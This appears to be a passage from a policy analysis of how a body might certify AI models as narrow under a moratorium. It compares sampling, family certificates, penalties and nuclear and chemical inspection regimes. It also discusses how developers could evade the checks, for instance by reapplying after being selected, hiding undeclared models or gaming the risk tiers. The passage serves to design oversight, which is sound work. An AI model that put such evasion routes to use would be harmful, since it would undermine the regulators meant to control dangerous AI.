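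One obstacle may be that developers can't predict what they will want to change. The European Union is considering similar plans for medical devices, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that they would cover only changes a company can foresee when it applies. Academic researchers may find changes even harder to foresee than companies do, because their next experiment often depends on the result of the last one. It is also unclear how specific a plan has to be, and a certifying body that accepted a vague one would be certifying models that nobody had yet described. The EU's AI Act already lets developers make changes they defined in advance without a new assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

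### When one mistake reaches every derivative

If testers wrongly pass a base model, they also pass everything built on it. Suppose a base with 58 derivatives isn't narrow, that none of the derivatives is either, and that the tests have a sensitivity of 90%:

- one test for the family: a 10% chance of 58 false passes and a 90% chance of none, or 5.8 on average;
- a separate test for each derivative: about 5.8 false passes, if the errors are independent.

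The averages are equal, but separate tests would give the certifying body a much better chance of noticing the problem. After refusing about 52 models with the same base, it would surely re-examine the six it had passed. With a family certificate, the first warning might come from someone who discovers what the model can do. Separate testing loses this advantage if all the tests share a blind spot, because all 58 derivatives could then pass.

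A mistaken refusal also applies to the whole family. If the tests wrongly fail 5% of narrow models, a family certificate creates a 5% chance that all 58 laboratories lose their exemption at once, while with separate tests about three of them would lose it. But a single successful appeal would restore the exemption for all 58.

Correcting a false pass would be slow. Medium reviews of 58 derivatives would take 3,480 person-days, or more than nine months for a body with 20 reviewers, and other applicants would have to wait. The body would also need a register that links each derivative to its base, as Epoch AI's database does.

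Defenders of family certificates can reply that testing a few bases allows much deeper tests. Light reviews of 58 derivatives would take 1,160 person-days. In the same time, the certifying body could spend 1,000 person-days on the base, five times as much as a deep review, and two days checking each derivative. If the extra work raised sensitivity from 90% to 98%, the average number of false passes would fall from 5.8 to about 1.2.

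For smaller families, the saving depends on which review each derivative would otherwise get. A deep review of the base model and short checks of its n derivatives take 200 + 2n person-days. This is less than n light reviews only if the family has at least 12 derivatives, which in biology would include ESM-2 and ProtBERT but not AlphaFold2 or ProtGPT2. It is less than n medium reviews if the family has at least four.

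Testing the base more deeply is the better use of labour when extra effort is likely to find what a quick test would miss and the derivatives stay close to the base. Most models built on ESM-2 probably meet both conditions, since they work with protein sequences and perform related tasks. Testing each derivative separately is safer when the base may have hidden general abilities that fine-tuning could bring out, or when a single false pass could do great harm. For example, the derivatives of a large language model trained on chemistry papers could differ widely in what they can do, so testers would have little reason to trust that one examination of the base had covered them all.

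## Testing a random sample

Under sampling-based certification, the certifying body accepts developers' declarations that their models are narrow and fully tests only a random sample. Medium reviews of all 3,000 scientific models in the central caseload would take about 651 person-years, even with family certificates. Medium reviews of a random 10% would take 82 person-years, which the 98 existing testers could just about supply if they did nothing else. The other 2,700 models would be certified based only on their developers' declarations.

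### How many tests it takes to find a non-narrow model

Suppose developers declare N models, d of them are not narrow, and the certifying body tests n chosen at random. Assume for now that a test always identifies a non-narrow model. The body then misses all d only if every model in its sample is narrow. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(N − d, n) of them contain only narrow models. This gives the hypergeometric formula:

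chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

A regulator usually knows what chance it wants and needs to find n. A good approximation comes from taking the non-narrow models one at a time. The first escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the tested models are all among the other N − 1, so the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and the last with probability 1 − n/(N − d + 1). Replacing each of these denominators with their average, N − (d − 1)/2, makes the d factors identical. If b is the accepted chance of missing all of them, then:

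n = (1 − b^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

With 1,200 models, the low estimate for all sciences, and a 95% chance of detection (b = 0.05):

- 60 non-narrow models: 0.0487 × 1,170.5 ≈ 57 tests;
- three non-narrow models: 0.6316 × 1,199 ≈ 757 tests;
- one non-narrow model: 0.95 × 1,200 = 1,140 tests.

A small sample can therefore reveal widespread cheating, but it will probably miss a single dangerous model. If only one of the 1,200 models isn't narrow, 57 tests have about a 5% chance of finding it. Even when cheating is widespread, 57 tests would include on average only about three of the 60 non-narrow models, and the rest would keep their certificates until the body investigated further.

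When a regulator is looking for a given rate of cheating, the number of tests it needs depends little on the total number of models. If 5% of 3,000 models weren't narrow, testing 58 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one of the 3,000 weren't narrow, the regulator would have to test 2,850 for the same chance of finding it.

Plant-health inspectors use the same mathematics to look for pests in shipments. In tables from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), a sample of 20 items from 1,000 gives 95% confidence of detecting an infestation only if at least 14% of the items are infested. NAPPO warns that sampling can't prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level. A regulator could tolerate a low rate of mistakes among small models, but even a low rate might be too high near 10^24 FLOP, where one general model could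 defeat the purpose of the moratorium.

### When the tests make mistakes

A non-narrow model can escape detection because the body never selects it or because the tests fail to identify it. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, which describes training for nuclear inspections, separates the selection probability from the identification probability. For AI models, the identification probability is the sensitivity of the tests. If the body tests a random 10% of models with 80% sensitivity, it has a 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% chance of catching a given non-narrow model.

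Lower sensitivity increases the number of tests needed, as the table shows for 1,200 models and a 95% chance of detection. The last column gives the labour for medium reviews, assuming perfect tests.

| Non-narrow models | Tests if sensitivity is 100% | Tests if sensitivity is 80% | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 72 | 16 |
| 12 | 264 | 330 | 72 |
| 3 | 757 | 947 | 206 |
| 1 | 1,140 | Impossible | 311 |

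The target cannot be met in the last row because testing all 1,200 models would still miss the one non-narrow model 20% of the time. Once the sample covers most of the models, better tests are the only way to improve detection.

Wrongly failing narrow models makes a sample's results harder to interpret. If the tests wrongly fail 5% of narrow models, as in the earlier illustration, 57 tests would produce about three failures even if every developer were honest. The chance of at least one would be about 95%, the same as the chance of catching a cheat when 60 models aren't narrow. A single failure would therefore be almost no evidence of widespread cheating. The body would have to follow up each failure with a deep review. Three reviews would add 600 person-days to the sample's 3,420.

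Sampling protects most honest developers from mistaken refusals. If the body tested 10% of 1,200 models, it would wrongly fail about six narrow ones, compared with about 60 if it tested them all.

### Whether the risk of a test deters cheating

The chance of a test may discourage developers from cheating even if the body rarely catches anyone. A developer who cares only about money gains by making a false declaration unless:

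chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

At 8%, the penalty must be more than 12.5 times the gain (1 ÷ 0.08). A company that expected to earn $2 million from a general chatbot disguised as a chemistry model would have to face a penalty above $25 million. If the regulator could also confiscate the $2 million, the additional penalty would have to exceed $23 million, or 11.5 times the gain.

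Repeated draws would reduce the penalty needed. If the body drew a new 10% sample each year from all the models in use, a non-narrow model would have a 34% chance of being caught within five years, assuming the tests make independent errors. The penalty would then need to be about three times the gain, though the developer would have had longer to profit. The possibility of an employee reporting the fraud would also reduce the penalty needed. A 20% chance of a report, independent of the sample, would raise the chance of being caught from 8% to about 26% and lower the necessary penalty to 3.8 times the gain.

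Large penalties are hard to apply fairly. An honest developer has a 10% chance of being selected and then a 5% chance of wrongly failing, so one in 200 honest developers would be punished if every failure led to a penalty. A fair regulator would punish only developers it could show had lied. If it could prove this in half of the cases it caught, a dishonest developer's chance of punishment would drop to 4%, and the penalty would have to be 25 times the gain from lying to deter it. Few university groups could pay that, so a ban on future applications might deter them more than a fine.

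Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A chemist who fine-tunes a general language model and believes the result is narrow doesn't think she is taking a risk, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect her decision. If she did worry about the penalty, she might not build the model, even if it would have been narrow. But if the sample turned up one such mistake, the body could warn everyone who used the same base model.

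Penalties also have little effect on developers a regulator can't reach, such as an anonymous group, a bankrupt start-up or a laboratory in a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and visa bans against states that don't cooperate, and disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. Those measures might influence a government, but they are out of proportion to a false declaration about one protein model. A company might also accept any fine if it believed a secret general model would make it dominant.

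### How nuclear inspectors choose items

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) samples nuclear material to check that states haven't diverted it to weapons. Its inspectors divide a site's material into groups of similar items, called strata, and check a random sample from each. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency measures a sample's performance by the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb (8 kg for plutonium).

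The IAEA uses this definition to set d. Suppose a store holds 1,200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state would have to empty four to get 8 kg, and inspectors would have to check about 632 containers for a 95% chance of detecting it. If each container held only 100 grams, the state would have to empty 80, and inspectors would have to check only about 43.

*Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* considers a state that empties as few containers as possible, which leaves the fewest defects for inspectors to find. If the containers hold different amounts, the number the state must empty is uncertain, and so is the sample size the inspectors need.

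AI models differ from each other far more than containers of plutonium do, and nobody knows how many non-narrow models would amount to a significant quantity. For models near 10^24 FLOP, the cautious assumption is that even one would, which would require testing at least 95% of such models. For models below 10^22 FLOP, which the MIRI draft leaves unregulated, the number could be very high.

The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 2025, or about two per location, according to the Egyptian news outlet El Balad's account of the agency's annual statement, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations. Its inspectors therefore visit most sites and sample the items there, whereas a certifying body that sampled 10% of models would never examine most of them.

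The agency also uses equipment that works between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals verified in 2025, along with nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images. A certifying body could use hashes of the weights as seals, but a hash can't show whether the model was narrow in the first place.

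Field work is a substantial cost. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, or between four and five days per verification. At the $1,000 a day assumed for AI testers, those days would cost about $14 million before travel, equipment and analysis. The same number of working days would be enough for about 233 medium reviews of scientific models.

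The IAEA accepts some chance of missing a diversion of one significant quantity, and a higher chance of missing a smaller one. El Balad reports that the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and reached conclusions for 179. It could conclude that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them. In another 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether the state had any undeclared material or activities. Sampling also depends on access. Iran has kept inspectors away from about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, so the IAEA could draw no conclusion about that material for 2025.

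### How chemical inspectors choose sites

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visits only some industrial sites each year, so its system is closer to certification by sampling. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three schedules, from weapons agents with little peaceful use to chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. States must also declare other plants that could make material for weapons.

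The treaty's Verification Annex sets stricter rules for the more dangerous chemicals. For the third schedule and the other plants, the OPCW selects sites at random, with odds weighted by how evenly inspections are spread around the world and what it knows about each plant. The annex limits the number of these inspections a country can receive each year to three plus 5% of its declared sites in these groups, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 20 sites could receive four inspections, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 could receive only 20, or one for every 50.

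A similar limit would work badly for AI. Developers in the United States and China build most of the biology models in Epoch AI's database, so their models would be the least likely to face a test. But both governments would sit on the MIRI draft's Executive Council and might well demand such a limit.

The organisation made 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and the end of August 2025, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). That is about 170 a year. It planned 200 for 2025, down from 241 a year before the pandemic, with 130 of the 200 at the other plants. If 4,000 such plants were open to inspection, an assumption for illustration, and all were equally likely to be chosen, 130 visits a year would give each plant about a 3% chance of a visit in any one year and a 28% chance of at least one in ten years.

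The OPCW therefore accepts that it won't inspect most of these plants in any one year. Random selection also can't find a site that a state never declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons it had declared. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it says the former government continually tried to mislead it.

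After that government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained much better access. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a UN official tells the council that more than a hundred other sites may have been involved in the weapons programme. OPCW (2026) reported that a sample from one location contained a chemical warfare agent and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

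A certifying body likewise could not select a model whose developer never declared it. It could look for undeclared models by searching scientific papers, as Epoch AI did, and checking the models it found against its register. That would find a university group that carelessly failed to declare a published model, but not a company that published nothing.

### Testing before or after release

The certifying body can prevent a non-narrow model from spreading if it tests the model before anyone else can use it. Testing afterwards spares scientists the wait, but a refusal may come too late, because nobody can recall open weights. About 23% of the biology models in Epoch AI's database have open weights, and only 3.8% are available solely through an API, an online connection that the developer can switch off.

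Suppose 23% of the 3,000 scientific models in the central caseload, or 690, have open weights, and 1% of these, about seven, aren't narrow. Testing a 10% sample with 80% sensitivity catches on average 0.55 of the seven each year, whether testing happens before or after release. Testing before release keeps the models it catches from the public, while testing after release lets the regulator identify which files people should stop using.

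Withholding the weights may not be enough if the developer has already published the training code and data. Epoch AI found that 28% of the biology models have open training code and 46% have open training data. With both, another laboratory could retrain a small model for a few thousand dollars. A certifying body that tests before release should therefore ask developers to withhold the code and data until it has decided.

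Testing a random sample of models before release is much less burdensome than testing every model. The developer would submit a hash of the finished weights, and the body would make a random draw the next day by a method both governments could check. Nine in ten developers could release their models within days, and the rest would wait about five months for a medium review. The average delay would be about half a month, but a doctoral student whose model was drawn would wait months longer than a rival whose model was not.

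The body would also have to stop developers from withdrawing after their model was selected. Otherwise a cheat could withdraw each time, change the weights slightly and apply again until the model escaped selection. A simple rule would be to test any selected model, even if the developer no longer wanted a certificate.

Testing after release has the advantage of examining what people actually use, including any text interface the developer has added since receiving the certificate. It makes sense for a model that users reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can still turn the model off.

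Testing large open-weight models before release is worth the delay. If Epoch AI's figure of 23% applied to the 60 models above 10^22 FLOP, about 14 a year would have open weights. Medium reviews of all 14 would take 840 person-days, or just under four person-years, so the body wouldn't need to sample this group. The true number could differ, because the 23% comes mostly from smaller models.

### Higher rates for riskier models

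A simple random sample doesn't use the information on the application form. In the earlier example of 1,000 models with ten that weren't narrow, a moderate first check sent 206 models for full testing, which caught 7.2 of the ten on average. Full testing of 206 models chosen at random, with the same 90% sensitivity, would catch an average of only 1.9. The first check would therefore be worth doing if it worked as well as assumed.

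A stratified sample is a compromise in which the body divides models into groups and tests more of the riskier ones. Suppose 100 of 1,200 models are high-risk because they are large or started from a general language model, and eight of the ten non-narrow models are in this group. The body has enough staff for 120 tests with 80% sensitivity:

- a uniform 10% sample catches 10 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.8 models on average;
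- testing 65% of the high-risk group and 5% of the rest catches 8 × 0.65 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 4.2.

The second plan finds about five times as many without any extra tests. But it also reduces the chance of catching a non-narrow model in the low-risk group to 4%, so the penalty would have to be 25 times the gain to deter developers there. Developers who understood this would try to get their models into the low-risk group. The sampling rate for that group should therefore never fall to zero, and reviewers should check the facts used to place a model in it.

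The US Department of Energy varies its inventory checks by the sensitivity of the nuclear material. Its standard calls for 95% confidence of detecting defects that affect 3% of items in the most sensitive category, 5% in the next and 10% in the lowest two. For 1,200 items, that means samples of about 94, 57 and 28. A certifying body could set sampling rates for small and medium-sized models in the same way, but if only one of 1,200 models were not narrow, even a sample of 94 would probably miss it.

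### Tests prompted by complaints

Complaints can lead testers to models that a random sample would probably miss. An employee might report that the training data included English text, or a user might notice that a protein model can write code. If 10% of models that attract credible complaints aren't narrow, compared with 1% of all models, testing in response to those complaints would find ten times as many non-narrow models per test as random testing. If 100 complaints arrived each year, each took one person-day to check, and 20 led to medium reviews, the work would take 1,300 person-days, or about six person-years.

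The OPCW's experience suggests that governments shouldn't be the only ones able to demand a test. Under its rules, any member state can request a short-notice inspection of another, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. The OPCW reports that no state had requested one as of October 2025, even though the organization had documented many chemical attacks in Syria after Syria joined the treaty. States may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing.

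The IAEA's nuclear inspectors carried out 3,011 verifications in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These included 183 complementary accesses, which let inspectors enter a location within 24 hours, sometimes with as little as two hours' notice. A certifying body should likewise be able to order a test itself, without waiting for one government to accuse another.

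Competitors could misuse a complaint system to delay each other's models. Letting a model stay in use while testers examine it would remove much of the incentive, but that would be risky if the developer of a large model was about to publish its weights. Complaints also depend on someone noticing a problem, and a drug company's private model has few users, all of whom may work for the company.

### Checking the models that skipped the tests

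A tiered system could use a small random sample to measure how often its first check is wrong. In the tiered example, 2,400 of the 3,000 models go to the lowest tier and receive certificates without a test. Medium reviews of 100 of them would take 27 person-years, increasing the system's labour by about a quarter.

This sample would be good at detecting a badly flawed check. If 5% of the models in the lowest tier weren't narrow, 100 tests with 80% sensitivity would find four on average and at least one about 98% of the time. The sample would be much less informative about a check that works well. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 models aren't narrow and the check misses 20% of them, which puts six in the lowest tier. The sample would find one about every five years. A year without a finding would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 90 of the 2,400 models weren't narrow. After five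 such years, the limit would fall to about 18 a year if the check and the kinds of model hadn't changed.

Invented applications would take less labour, but a random sample of real models could include one disguised in a way the body's staff had never thought of. The body should therefore use both methods and do its deepest elicitation on the sampled models whose paperwork looks most ordinary.
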